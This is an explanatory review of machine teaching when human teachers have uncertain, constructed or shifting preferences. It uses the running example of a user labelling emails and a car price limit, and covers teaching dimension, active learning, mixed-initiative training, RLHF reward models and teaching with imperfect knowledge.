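# Teachers who do not know the target: uncertain and constructed preferences in human teaching

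## What it means to teach without knowing the target

People teach AI systems largely by judging examples. They sort messages, score a chatbot's answers or pick the better of two drafts, and a machine infers what they want from these judgements. Most of the theory behind this practice assumes that the person already knows the answer and only needs to communicate it. That is often true, but some people are asked to judge before they have made up their minds.

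Suppose that Ruth, who handles purchasing for a small company, wants her email assistant to hold back messages that are "too pushy". She starts with a supplier who has written four times in a week, and labels him pushy without hesitating. She labels a charity's "last chance" appeal pushy too. The next message is from a colleague who has chased her three times about a form she forgot, and she decides that this one is fine. But the supplier was also waiting for a reply she owed him, so she doubts her first label. By the tenth message she is still working out what she counts as pushy, and she could not say whether she held this view before she started.

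Ruth is the *teacher*, the party that supplies examples, labels, ratings or answers. The assistant is the *learner*, which has to infer something from what she supplies. The *target* is the rule, category or preference that the learner should learn, here the line between pushy and acceptable.

Theories of machine teaching usually take the target as given. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The geologist knows the correct boundaries but cannot transfer them directly to the students, so chooses rock samples that will convey them. A learner with algorithm $A$ turns a training set $D$ into a rule $A(D)$. Machine learning starts from $D$ and looks for a good rule, whereas machine teaching starts from the target, $\theta^*$, and looks for a $D$, preferably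 a small one, that brings $A(D)$ to $\theta^*$ or close to it. (The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest training set that identifies the target.) The paper compares this to sending a coded message, with the examples as the code and the learner as the decoder. The target is the message in this comparison, so Ruth has nothing to encode if she has no $\theta^*$.

### Who chooses the items

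*The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) distinguishes three protocols by who chooses the examples, which here are the emails Ruth labels.

In *teacher-initiated* training, Ruth picks messages from her inbox that she thinks will be instructive, labels them, and stops when she thinks the assistant has learned the task. In *learner-initiated* training, the assistant picks a message and asks her to label it. The standard form is active learning, in which the algorithm uses the labels it already has to choose each new question. Ruth then acts only as an "oracle", which supplies labels on demand.

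In *mixed-initiative* training, either side may choose the next item. In the version that Suh and colleagues analyse, Ruth leads for a limited number of messages, or until she chooses to stop, and then the assistant asks questions that build on what she has supplied. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, describe a looser arrangement in which the teacher may give examples without being asked, so the assistant has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask. The distinction is still in use. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of tools for marking regions in images, describes systems that propose a view of the image and let the person choose where to mark it.

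Learner-initiated training spares Ruth from planning a lesson, but it doesn't solve her problem. She can be hopeless at choosing examples and still do well, as long as she has the right label for whatever comes up. She doesn't have those labels. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Boyd-Graber and colleagues point out in *ALTO*, which presents a system for labelling documents, that active learning can reduce the number of labels needed if you know what labels you want, but that settling on the set of labels remains difficult.

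### Undiscovered, constructed and shifting preferences

"Ruth doesn't know what she wants" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

Ruth may have an *undiscovered preference*, a stable preference that she doesn't yet know she has. Suppose she believes she hates automatic reminders. If she received them for a month, she would find that she relies on them, and the same would have been true a year ago. So a right answer exists before anyone asks her, and the answer she gives is wrong. The idea comes from economics, where Plott called it the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996).

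Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, formally model an agent who has true tastes, $B$, which never change, and beliefs about those tastes at time $t$, written $B^t$. She chooses whatever looks best according to $B^t$, and experience corrects her beliefs. They give the example of celeriac, which one of them had never eaten and expected to dislike, but liked very much when she tried it. People don't voluntarily try what they expect to dislike, so in the basic model a mistaken dislike lasts for life.

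Extra time to think does little for Ruth here, and so does rewording the question, unless the new wording persuades her to try something. More items help if they include things she would not have picked herself and she gets to live with them. Labelling fifty more reminders as pushy would teach her nothing about what it is like to depend on one. Delaney and colleagues also distinguish learning about one's tastes from learning about the world. If Ruth finds out that the supplier's emails come from a machine, she may well change her label, but she has learned about the supplier rather than about her own tastes.

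A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Suppose a recruiter writes to Ruth about a good job with a deadline. If she is asked whether the message is too pushy, she thinks of the deadline and says yes. If she is asked whether the assistant should have hidden it, she thinks of the job and says no. Neither answer misreports an earlier judgment, because she hadn't made one.

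In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic drew on experiments in which people's rankings changed with the method of asking. He concluded that for complex or unfamiliar choices, people do not read their preferences off a "master list". He quotes a comparison by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. Values might be like body temperature, which people have and report with some bias. They might be like the multiplication table, which people know. Or they might not exist until somebody asks. Slovic finds this last view most compatible with the evidence.

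On that view, a different question can change the answer outright. More time and more items may still be worth having, since they raise more considerations and Ruth may settle on a position she is happy to defend. But she will have built that position, and working through the same considerations differently might have led her to another.

Constructed preferences shade into what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers with no preference behind them. If the assistant asks Ruth to score an automatic "message received" for pushiness out of ten, she will probably give a number, but it will mean nothing. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the item: a constructed answer responds to real considerations, so it carries some information about what matters to the person, whereas a non-attitude arises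 when the item offers no basis for a preference.

With a *shifting criterion*, Ruth does have a standard, but it changes as she works through the pile. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of someone labelling web pages as being about gardening or not, who includes botanical gardens at first and later decides to exclude them. A more recent name is "criteria drift", from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which explains that people need criteria to grade a machine's outputs but also need to grade outputs to find their criteria.

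It is hard to say whether a right answer exists before the question in this case, because an answer is right only relative to Ruth's standard at the time. The supplier's email was pushy by the standard she held at the first message, but perhaps not by the one she held at the tenth. Seeing more emails shifts her standard, so just adding labels can make the record less consistent. Spending time reviewing the old labels helps, and asking a different question can too. Simard and colleagues suggest breaking a concept into parts, which for Ruth might be "chases a reply" and "invents a deadline". If she later decides that chasing a reply is acceptable, she can reclassify that part without relabeling every email.

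### Slips of the hand, and knowledge without words

Teaching without knowing the target is different from making a mistake. In an ordinary error, the teacher knows the target but slips, as when Ruth means to press "fine" and presses "pushy". If she sees the label again, she will correct it.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models the difference between someone who knows what they like and someone who is still learning it. A person chooses repeatedly among several options with different average rewards. In the standard account, the person knows which option is best and has a small probability, $\epsilon$, of picking another one. These mistakes are independent of one another, so an observer who waits long enough can take the most frequent choice to be the best. When the person is still learning, each choice depends on what they have tried so far,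 and a bad first experience can keep them away from the best option permanently. The paper gives the example of a robot that helps to organise a desk. If the owner is still trying out arrangements, a robot that treats each one as a considered choice will learn the wrong preferences.

Ruth might also know the target but be unable to define it. She recognises a pushy email at a glance and gives the same verdict every time. Zhu and colleagues discuss a person who knows exactly what information they want to extract from web documents and can point to good examples of it, but could not write down the model that would extract it. Such a teacher has a fixed target and knows it well enough to label examples correctly, so teaching by example suits them very well. Ruth's failure to explain herself is therefore only weak evidence that she has no view. A fluent definition would also be weak evidence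 that she has one, because she might have made it up on the spot.

### How preference labels train a reward model

The same issues arise on a much larger scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to what people want. Its raw material is the *preference label*, a record that a person rated one output above another, or gave an output a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source; the label records that the second answer won. Developers use many such labels to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would judge an output. It is often a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that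 produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The developers then tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

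Using $r$ assumes a fixed preference, because $r$ does not depend on the day, the wording of the question or the rater's state of mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual abstraction, in which every label is a noisy sample from one stable probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$. If that is true, collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to the target. The paper then lets the score also depend on the rater's state $s$, so the labels reflect an average over states, $\mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s))\big]$. Independent fluctuations around a stable centre still cancel out in this average, but a lasting shift in one direction does not.

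Suppose that over several months Ruth compares the same two reminders, one curt and one chatty, a hundred times, and picks the curt one 73 times. A reward model fitted to those labels alone will score the curt reminder about 1 higher. She may have preferred it throughout and slipped 27 times. She may have chosen the chatty one the first 27 times, then changed her mind and chosen the curt one ever since. Or the question may have been worded differently on the days she chose the chatty one. The training objective adds up the labels without regard to their order or circumstances, so the score gap is the same in all three cases. If she changed her mind, a 73% preference describes neither her old standard nor her new one.

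How much this matters depends on the task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences, and the South African example looks like one of them. They worry about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where raters are more likely to be in Ruth's position.

Four questions help to tell one case of teaching from another:

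1. Was there a fixed target? For an undiscovered preference, yes. For a constructed one, no. For a shifting criterion, only at any given moment, though it may settle in the end.
2. Did the teacher know it? Knowing here means being able to give the right label, whether or not the teacher can explain it.
3. Who chose the items? A teacher who chooses may never pick the email that would have changed her mind, and a learner that chooses may ask about things on which she has no view.
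4. What did the learner end up with? It always ends up with something. The assistant will go on sorting Ruth's mail next week by whatever rule it inferred, and that rule may match her settled preference, her first guess, an average of several standards, or the way somebody happened to word the question.

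## Teaching a computer a price limit: who should choose the examples

Teaching is easiest to analyse when the teacher has no doubts. Suh and colleagues compared the three protocols on a task of this kind, first in theory and then with 481 online workers. Each worker imagined buying a car with the help of a robot assistant. In one version, prices run from 10,000 to 30,000 dollars and the worker will pay up to 19,000. The robot knows that there is a limit but not what it is, and the worker can only tell it whether a given price is acceptable. The instructions remove any doubt about the limit by stating that the worker has exactly 19,000 dollars in the bank, so a car that costs one dollar more is out of reach.

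So the target is fixed, and the teacher knows it because the experimenters have written it down. The remaining question is who should choose the prices.

### Two labels or fourteen

At the start the robot has about 20,000 candidate limits, one for every whole dollar. Each label eliminates some of them. If the worker calls 18,000 acceptable, every limit below 18,000 goes. The candidates that still agree with all the labels so far make up the *version space*. If $H$ is the set of rules that the learner considers and $D$ is the set of labelled examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, then

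$$VS(D) = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n\}$$

The robot has learned the limit when a single rule remains. (On a continuous scale no finite set of labels gets that far, so there Suh and colleagues only require every remaining rule to come within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the target.)

A worker who knows the limit can teach it to the computer with two labels, marking 19,000 as acceptable and 19,001 as unacceptable. Only one limit fits both labels, so the teaching dimension (TD) of a price limit is 2. It would still be 2 if prices ran to a million dollars or were given to the cent. Goldman and Kearns (1992) named this measure in *On the Complexity of Teaching*.

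The robot can't name those two prices, because it hasn't yet learned where the limit is. If it has to choose the examples, its best method is binary search, which always asks about the middle of the remaining range. It asks about 20,000 (unacceptable), then 15,000 (acceptable), then 17,500 (acceptable), then 18,750, and so on, for a total of 14 questions. The *active-learning label complexity*, or AL, is the number of labels an active learner needs to guarantee its result. For a limit on a line, AL grows with the logarithm of the precision, so doubling the number of possible prices adds one question.

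*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) explains the gap in terms of information. A learner that picks a yes-or-no question doesn't know the answer in advance, so on average it gains at most one bit, equivalent to halving its options. A teacher who knows the target also knows which options an example will eliminate, and can choose one that eliminates far more than half, which is how the two labels at 19,000 and 19,001 narrow the options as much as 14 halvings would.

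In the second version of the task, the worker accepts only prices within a range. Prices run from 500 to 1,500 dollars, and the worker will take a car priced from 1,260 to 1,360, believing that anything cheaper will break down and anything more expensive is unaffordable. TD is 4, with one acceptable and one unacceptable price at each end of the range, and AL is 26. Halving doesn't work at first, because a "no" at 1,000 doesn't show whether the range is above or below. The robot has to try the middle, then the quarters, then the eighths, until it finds an acceptable price. Its third question, at 1,250, misses the range by 10 dollars, and its seventh, at 1,375, misses by 15. The fourteenth, at about 1,312, is the first inside the range, and two binary searches of six questions each then find the ends. Suh and colleagues call the first stage "blind search". It takes longer the narrower the range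 is, and for a very narrow range active learning is hardly better than asking about prices at random.

In both tasks TD is smaller than AL, and it can never be larger. Suh and colleagues call their version of this result the "Fundamental Law of Interactive Classifier Training", though Rivest's *Being Taught can be Faster than Asking Questions* had compared teacher-chosen with learner-chosen examples long before. Suppose an active learner asks questions until it can guarantee its result, and we list every question with its answer. Any rule that agrees with the whole list must be close enough to the target, since otherwise the learner would have had to keep asking. A teacher who knows the target could therefore teach it by giving the same list at the start. TD is the size of the smallest set of examples that teaches the target, so TD ≤ AL.

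The proof relies on the target at one point. The answers on the list have to be the answers that the target gives.

### A safety net for bad teachers

TD assumes the best possible teacher, and real people do worse. Suh and colleagues sort teachers into three "ability states". An *optimal* teacher gives a smallest teaching set and stops. A *seed* teacher doesn't do that, but names at least one acceptable item in each acceptable region, such as a car at 1,300 dollars in the second task. Everyone else is *naive*. In their mixed-initiative protocol, the teacher goes first and gives at most TD examples. The table shows the worst-case number of labels for each arrangement. AL<sub>B</sub> is the part of AL used for blind search.

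| Who chooses the examples | Optimal teacher | Seed teacher | Naive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher first, then learner | TD | TD + (AL − AL<sub>B</sub>) | TD + AL |
| Learner | AL | AL | AL |
| Teacher | TD | unlimited | unlimited |

The bottom row has the widest spread. A teacher who chooses all the examples may need only two labels, or may call 12,000 acceptable, then 15,000, then 18,000, and never mention a price that is too high. No number of such examples gives the robot an upper bound. "Unlimited" also covers teachers who stop too early because they think the robot has learned the limit.

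If the learner chooses the examples, the teacher's skill makes no difference. The method in the top row keeps most of the benefit of a good teacher and limits the damage from a bad one. On the price-limit task, two useless examples use up two labels, and the robot then asks its usual 14 questions, for a total of 16. On the range task, the worst total is 30. Because TD is at most AL, the worst case never exceeds 2AL. A seed teacher on the range task also saves the robot the 14 questions it would need to find its first acceptable price.

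### What the workers did

The human results fit the theory well. Workers who only answered questions all needed exactly 14 labels for the limit and 26 for the range. Workers in the mixed-initiative groups, without any coaching, averaged 6.6 and 13.1. In those groups, 19 of 38 workers on the limit task and 12 of 31 on the range task gave a perfect teaching set and finished at once.

Workers in sole charge did much worse. On the first task, 15 of 38 stopped before pinning down the limit, and on the second, 22 of 37 stopped before pinning down the range. Others didn't know they had finished. Of those who opened with a perfect set, 8 of 20 on the first task and 3 of 15 on the second went on to add more. Their comments suggest that many misunderstood the robot. Some thought it needed to see a typical price from the middle of the range as well as the ends, and one person in the pilot entered every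 acceptable price. Another pilot participant, who had to answer the robot's questions, wanted fewer of them: "if I had my way I would only answer 4 questions".

Suh and colleagues also tried to coach the teachers. The ideal examples depend on the teacher's limit, which the robot has yet to learn, so the hints showed ideal examples for made-up limits. On the first task, workers read that if their limit were 20,000, they could show the robot 20,000 as acceptable and 20,001 as unacceptable, and they saw a second pair for a limit of 24,000. In every condition, more people taught optimally with a hint than without one. On the range task, a step-by-step explanation with short quizzes worked better than the examples alone.

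These results describe only people who labelled everything correctly. Suh and colleagues removed anyone who got a label wrong, 13 people on the first task and 46 on the second, to match the theory, which assumes correct labels. That is 59 people out of 481, which is a lot for a task in which the right answer is on the screen. The remaining groups on the range task are also uneven, with 20 people who answered questions and 37 who chose their own prices, presumably because giving 26 answers offers more chances to make a mistake. Overall, 3.5% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 4% when the robot asked and 2.2% when the worker picked the price.

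Workers also gave labels much faster when the robot asked. On the range task, they gave 17.3 a minute, compared with 2.8 when they chose the prices themselves. Suh and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to an example someone else has chosen.

### A robot that asks questions

How people feel about the questions also matters, since a teacher who finds them irritating may stop answering. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise simple figures made from two paper shapes, such as a "house", which was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. Each person taught four figures in four sessions. Simon asked no questions in the first session. In the other three, it asked after every label, only when the teacher's examples had become uninformative, or only when the teacher said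 "do you have any questions?". People were free to ignore the questions.

Without questions, only 6 of the 24 teachers taught their figure exactly. Although there were just 552 possible combinations of shapes, people lost track of what they had covered and overestimated how much Simon had learned. Teaching went better in all three questioning modes, with no significant difference between them in what Simon learned. But the teachers felt least in control when Simon asked a question every turn, and some disliked being bombarded. Of the two milder modes, two thirds preferred the one that let them decide when Simon could ask.

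People answered a larger share of Simon's questions when the robot asked every turn than when it asked less, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. One reason may be that Simon could only ask for one shape to be swapped at a time, so in the modes where it asked less, more of its questions served only as steps toward later ones, and people could tell. Another may be that teachers who had started out in charge had a plan and didn't want to drop it.

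The comparison with the silent robot is slightly unreliable. Everyone taught in silence first, so they had more practice by the time the robot asked questions, and each mode always went with the same figure. The order of the two milder modes varied, so the first problem doesn't affect the preference between them.

In a follow-up with the same kind of figure, Cakmak and Thomaz worked out how a teacher can rule out all the irrelevant features at once, which a learner's questions can't do. The teacher shows one house, then a second that differs in every feature that doesn't matter. A learner can't safely ask about such a different house, because if the answer were "no" it wouldn't know which change was to blame. It has to vary one feature at a time, which is tedious for people but easy for a machine. When teachers gave those two examples and then let the learner ask questions, all of them taught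 the figure completely. To choose the second example, though, a teacher must know which features don't matter, and so must already have the rule.

One person said that teaching the robot that asked a question every turn was "really easy because I didn't have to think". That is a good thing for a teacher who already has a picture of a house in mind, but less reassuring for one who hasn't yet decided what counts.

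### Ruth buys a car

Suppose Ruth, who had trouble sorting her emails, now wants to buy a car, and nobody gives her a price limit. She knows she would pay 18,500 dollars and would not pay 19,500, but she is unsure about the prices in between.

Ruth fits none of the table's columns and is in a fourth state. Suh and colleagues assume that even the naive teacher labels any price correctly and is unhelpful only in choosing prices. Ruth may choose her examples sensibly and still have no correct labels for them. Teachers who have the right labels for only some items are a milder case of the same problem. The promise of at most 2AL doesn't cover Ruth either. The robot will still finish within 16 labels, but the promise was that it would have found the target by then, and in her case there may be no target.

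The next three calculations are not in the 2016 study, though they use its price-limit task.

First, Ruth gains less by leading than a worker with an exact limit, who saved 12 labels. She tells the robot that 18,500 is acceptable and 19,500 is not. That leaves 1,000 possible limits, from 18,500 to 19,499, and ten more halvings, since $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$. She gives 12 labels in all, which is 2 fewer than the 14 the robot alone would have needed.

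In general, a teacher who is sure of the limit only to within a band of $w$ dollars needs about $2 + \log_2 w$ labels, while the robot alone needs $\log_2 20{,}000 \approx 14.3$. The two are equal when $w$ is 5,000, so a teacher with a wider band does better to let the robot start. In Mirenzi and Admoni's terms, Ruth can pass on only the information she has, and narrowing 20,000 candidates to 1,000 provides a little over four bits.

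Saving those two labels may even take Ruth half a minute longer. If the speeds from the range task carried over, two prices of her own would take her about 43 seconds, as long as twelve answers.

The ten remaining questions all fall inside the band, because binary search asks only about prices where the answer is still open. If the robot had chosen the questions from the start, it would have reached the band by its fourth question, at 18,750. *Learning from Weak Teachers* (Urner, Ben David and Shamir, 2012) models labellers who get worse near the boundary between categories, where binary search asks nearly all its questions.

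Suppose that Ruth's answers inside the band are effectively random. Ten answers give 1,024 possible sequences, each leading to a single limit, so the robot ends up with an exact figure that could be almost any amount between 18,500 and 19,499 dollars. Two random points in a band of width $w$ are $w/3$ apart on average, so if she repeated the exercise next week, the two limits would typically differ by about 333 dollars. The robot might settle on 18,743 the first time and 19,076 the second.

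Coin flips are an extreme assumption, because Ruth is probably more willing to say yes near the bottom of the band than near the top. If her chance of accepting falls steadily from 100% at 18,500 dollars to zero at 19,500, two runs still differ by about 200 dollars.

Nothing in the record would reveal this. A contradiction requires two labels that no single limit can satisfy, such as yes to 19,200 and no to 19,100. Binary search never tests a price whose label already follows from earlier answers, so Ruth cannot contradict herself. Her answers form a teaching set, in the sense of the proof above, for a limit that she doesn't hold. Simon's learning method guarded against mistakes by keeping the rules that agreed with the most labels, but that helps only if the labels can conflict.

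A less efficient learner would have detected the problem. Suppose the robot uses its ten questions to ask about ten evenly spaced prices in the band, in random order. There are again 1,024 patterns of answers, but only 11 are compatible with any limit. Someone who answers by flipping a coin will therefore contradict themselves about 99 times in 100. Someone with a real limit will answer consistently, and the robot will learn that limit to within about 90 dollars, which is less precise than the more efficient method.

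In the third calculation Ruth does have a limit, but it changes. It starts at 19,000, and she correctly rejects 19,500. Then she looks at what 19,000 buys and raises her limit to 20,000. The robot continues its search below 19,500, where every price is now acceptable to her. She says yes ten times, and it settles on 19,499, which was not her limit before or after the change. All her answers were correct when she gave them, and once again they don't conflict.

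Ten acceptances in a row are at least a clue, because they would happen in only about one in a thousand searches if the limit were equally likely to be anywhere in the band. A robot that noticed this could ask about 19,500 again. Ordinary binary search does not, because it treats that label as settled. A slip has the same effect. If a worker with a limit of 19,000 presses the wrong button at 17,500, the robot will learn a limit of 17,499.

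### Has newer theory dropped the known target?

Recent work has relaxed many assumptions about the learner but few about the teacher's knowledge of the target. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) still defines a teacher as a mapping from each concept to examples consistent with it, so the concept must be settled before the examples are chosen. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026), the learner sometimes misjudges whether a rule fits an example, but the teacher knows both the target and how often these errors happen. By one of its theorems, if the errors affect all concepts alike and happen less than half the time, extra examples can never lower the chance of success. The theorem requires correctly labelled examples, which Ruth can't supply. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) explicitly treats the target as a hidden variable "known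 to the teacher and unknown to the learner".

Two studies do give the teacher something to be unsure about. In *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation*, Balzan, Santos and colleagues (2025) simulate a teacher with groups of students who can each see only some features of a concept. The teacher is unsure only about the students, and has to work out which features they can see. When the teacher stops too soon, questions from the students fill the gaps, much as the robot's questions helped workers who thought they had finished. Making the teacher continue also fills the gaps.

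Mirenzi and Admoni describe "teacher-model drift", which sounds closer to Ruth's problem but concerns the teacher's picture of the learner. When several people take turns teaching a robot, each one's idea of what the robot knows goes out of date while the others are teaching. In their simulations, teaching by someone with an up-to-date idea takes about half as many rounds as letting the learner choose its own questions, and drift reduces that advantage. The target itself does not change, and the 101 people in their experiment, who taught a robot to lay a table, had an image of the correct arrangement in front of them.

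The assumption extends even to matters of taste. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017), a survey of learning by asking, defines the teacher as a party that "holds a function" and returns its value for any item. In one example, a restaurant owner finds out what a customer likes by offering samples of dishes the customer has never ordered. The customer's taste is the function, and it already has a value for each of those dishes.

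*Teaching and learning in uncertainty* (Jog and Loh, 2019) drops the assumption that the teacher already knows the answer. The teacher has to learn the answer, a single bit, while teaching it. The teacher receives a series of noisy readings of that bit and, after each one, sends one bit to the student over an unreliable line. The teacher can forward each reading or send a current best guess based on all the readings so far. If the student takes a majority vote over everything received, and the line is fairly clean, forwarding the raw readings works better. A likely reason is that an early wrong guess gets repeated, whereas the errors in raw readings are independent and cancel out. Once the line corrupts more than about 15% of the messages, sending the best guess is always better.

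*Statistical Mean Estimation with Coded Relayed Observations* (Ling, Yang and Scarlett, 2025) extends the problem from a single bit to an unknown average. The teacher collects readings in blocks and sends the student a coded summary of each block. If the line between them is good enough, the student's chance of a large error shrinks as fast as it would if the student had seen every reading directly. So in this setting, a teacher who starts out not knowing the average need not slow the student down.

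This helps Ruth if she has an undiscovered limit, a price above which she would regret the purchase, and each test drive gives her a rough indication of it. Then she resembles Jog and Loh's teacher, and it may be better for her to report how she felt about each car than to keep announcing her latest estimate of her limit. But their teacher is certain to find the answer eventually because every reading measures the same fixed quantity. If Ruth makes up her answers as she goes, there is no such quantity to measure. Averaging her answers would still produce a figure near the middle of the band, and collecting more of them would make that figure look more reliable. If her limit moves, the average will mix the old limit with the new one.

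### What Ruth can still teach

She does know where her doubts begin and end. Her first two labels, yes to 18,500 and no to 19,500, were both sound. The trouble started when the robot asked about prices she was unsure of and let her answer only yes or no.

If the robot also accepts "undecided" as a label, it has to learn the band of undecided prices, which can be taught with the same kind of examples as in the range task. Four examples define the band exactly: 18,500 is acceptable, 18,501 and 19,499 are undecided, and 19,500 is unacceptable. In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher*, Frazier, Goldman and colleagues (1994) studied the general problem of learning both what a teacher knows and where the gaps are. They show that this is possible for several kinds of rule, but that the gaps make some others much harder to learn.

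Nobody is certain at 18,500 and undecided at 18,501, so the edges of the band are vague too, and searching for them to the dollar would repeat the mistake of looking for an exact limit. A rough answer takes fewer questions and describes Ruth's preferences more accurately. Starting from scratch, the robot gets its first "undecided" at the fourth question, and four more questions on each side locate both edges to within 80 dollars. That makes 12 questions, two fewer than the search for an exact limit, and most of them concern prices on which Ruth has something to say. The robot can then buy without asking below the band, refuse above it, and show her any car priced within it.

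The hints might also be useful for a different purpose. Suh and colleagues used made-up limits to show people how to teach. For Ruth, they could show what a given limit would commit her to. A limit of 18,600 would rule out the car at 18,700 that she drove on Saturday, while a limit of 19,400 would require her to accept one at 19,300 that she thought overpriced. She may find that she minds one of these much more than the other. The robot can give such hints at any time, because it can invent a limit without knowing hers.

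Nobody in the 2016 study used the hints like this, because every worker already had a figure. That also made the hints harmless, since someone told that the limit is 19,000 will not be swayed by examples at 20,000 and 24,000. Ruth might be, if Slovic is right that people construct such answers from whatever is in front of them. Both examples are above anything she was willing to pay when she started. A robot that used hints on her would at least have to show limits from both ends of her band and check later whether the order had made a difference.

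## Teachers who have only some of the right answers

Ruth had sound labels for some car prices and none for the rest. Many teachers have similar gaps simply because they haven't looked everything up. Someone who trains volunteers to tell butterflies from moths may own a thousand photographs and have expert labels for fifty. Every photograph shows one or the other, whether or not anyone has checked.

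*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) examines when such a teacher still succeeds. The roles are the reverse of Ruth's, with a tutoring program teaching a person who wants to identify species for a wildlife survey. The program chooses the images and shows their labels.

The task goes back to *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, in which Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) tried to make paid online workers better at labelling instead of just measuring their reliability. Experts label a small "teaching set" of images, and the program trains workers on it. The hope is that workers who can classify those images can also classify the ones nobody has labelled.

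### A learner that keeps score

The robot in the car example crossed out a candidate for good as soon as one label contradicted it. Devidze and colleagues assume a more forgiving learner, who gives each possible rule $h$ a score. Every label that the rule gets wrong multiplies its score by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After a set of labels $S$, the score is

$$Q(h \mid S) = Q_0(h)\,(1-\eta)^{m(h,S)}$$

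Here $Q_0(h)$ is the starting score, which stands for what the learner believed beforehand, and $m(h,S)$ is the number of labels in $S$ that contradict the rule. To classify something, the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score.

Suppose a learner is choosing between two rules, the target and a rival, with equal scores and a learning rate of one half. Someone labels a moth as a butterfly, and the rival rule makes the same mistake. The target's score halves, so the learner now favours the rival two to one. A correct label on an image that the rival gets wrong halves the rival's score and makes the odds even again. A correct label on an image that both rules classify correctly changes nothing. At a learning rate of 1, the wrong label would have cut the target's score to zero, and no later label could restore it.

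This tolerance requires extra labels. At a rate of 1, a single correct label can eliminate the rival. At a rate of one half, it takes ten correct labels to push the rival below a thousandth of the target's score. If a fifth of the labels that separate the two rules are wrong, every five such labels halve the rival's relative score a net three times, so reaching the same lead takes about 17 labels on average. The learner still comes to favor the target, provided that the teacher is right more often than wrong.

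Devidze and colleagues never show their learner a wrong label, so this arithmetic only extends their formula to a case they don't cover. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* draws the same contrast for correct labels that the learner misreads. If a learner discards every rule that a label seems to contradict, and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that each label contradicts the target, it has only a 35% chance of keeping the target through ten labels. A learner who counts how many labels each rule fits can recover from such mistakes.

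### Misjudging the student

A tutoring program also has to guess what the student believes at the start and how fast the student learns. Devidze and colleagues find that errors about starting beliefs do little harm. If the program's estimate of every starting score lies between $1-\delta_1$ and $1+\delta_2$ times the true value, the student's final error is at most

$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}$$

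where $\varepsilon$ is the error that the program was aiming for. They checked this with simulated students, using 160 labelled images of butterflies and moths, 67 possible rules, a learning rate of 0.5 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001. The largest misjudgement they tried was 80% in either direction. That multiplies the bound by nine, so the student still gets fewer than one image in a hundred wrong.

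Errors about the learning rate can ruin the lesson. The proof uses a student who considers two rules, the right one and one that gets every image wrong. Suppose the student starts out favouring the wrong rule 100 to 1 and learns at a rate of 0.5, but the program calculates with a rate of 0.9, at which each image would cut the odds to a tenth. After five images, the program calculates that the odds on the wrong rule are down to 1 to 1,000, and stops. Each image has only halved the odds, so the student still favours the wrong rule by about three to one. Reaching 1 to 1,000 would have taken 17 images. If the program had used a rate of 0.1, it would have shown 110.

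A wrong learning rate makes the program estimate incorrectly both how useful each image is and when the student has learned enough. In the simulations, the second error caused most of the harm. Devidze and colleagues therefore suggest that the program decide when to stop by measuring the student's real progress. In the two-rule example, a quiz after the fifth image would probably have revealed the problem.

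Other work supports watching the student. Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) studied a simple statistical learner in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*. A teacher who knew exactly how the learner learned could convey the target with a finite number of examples, but with a teacher who didn't, the learner only gradually approached it. When the teacher could interact with the learner, a finite number of examples was again enough in the best case, and learning was faster in the worst. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher sets "exams" to estimate the state of a learner it can't fully observe.

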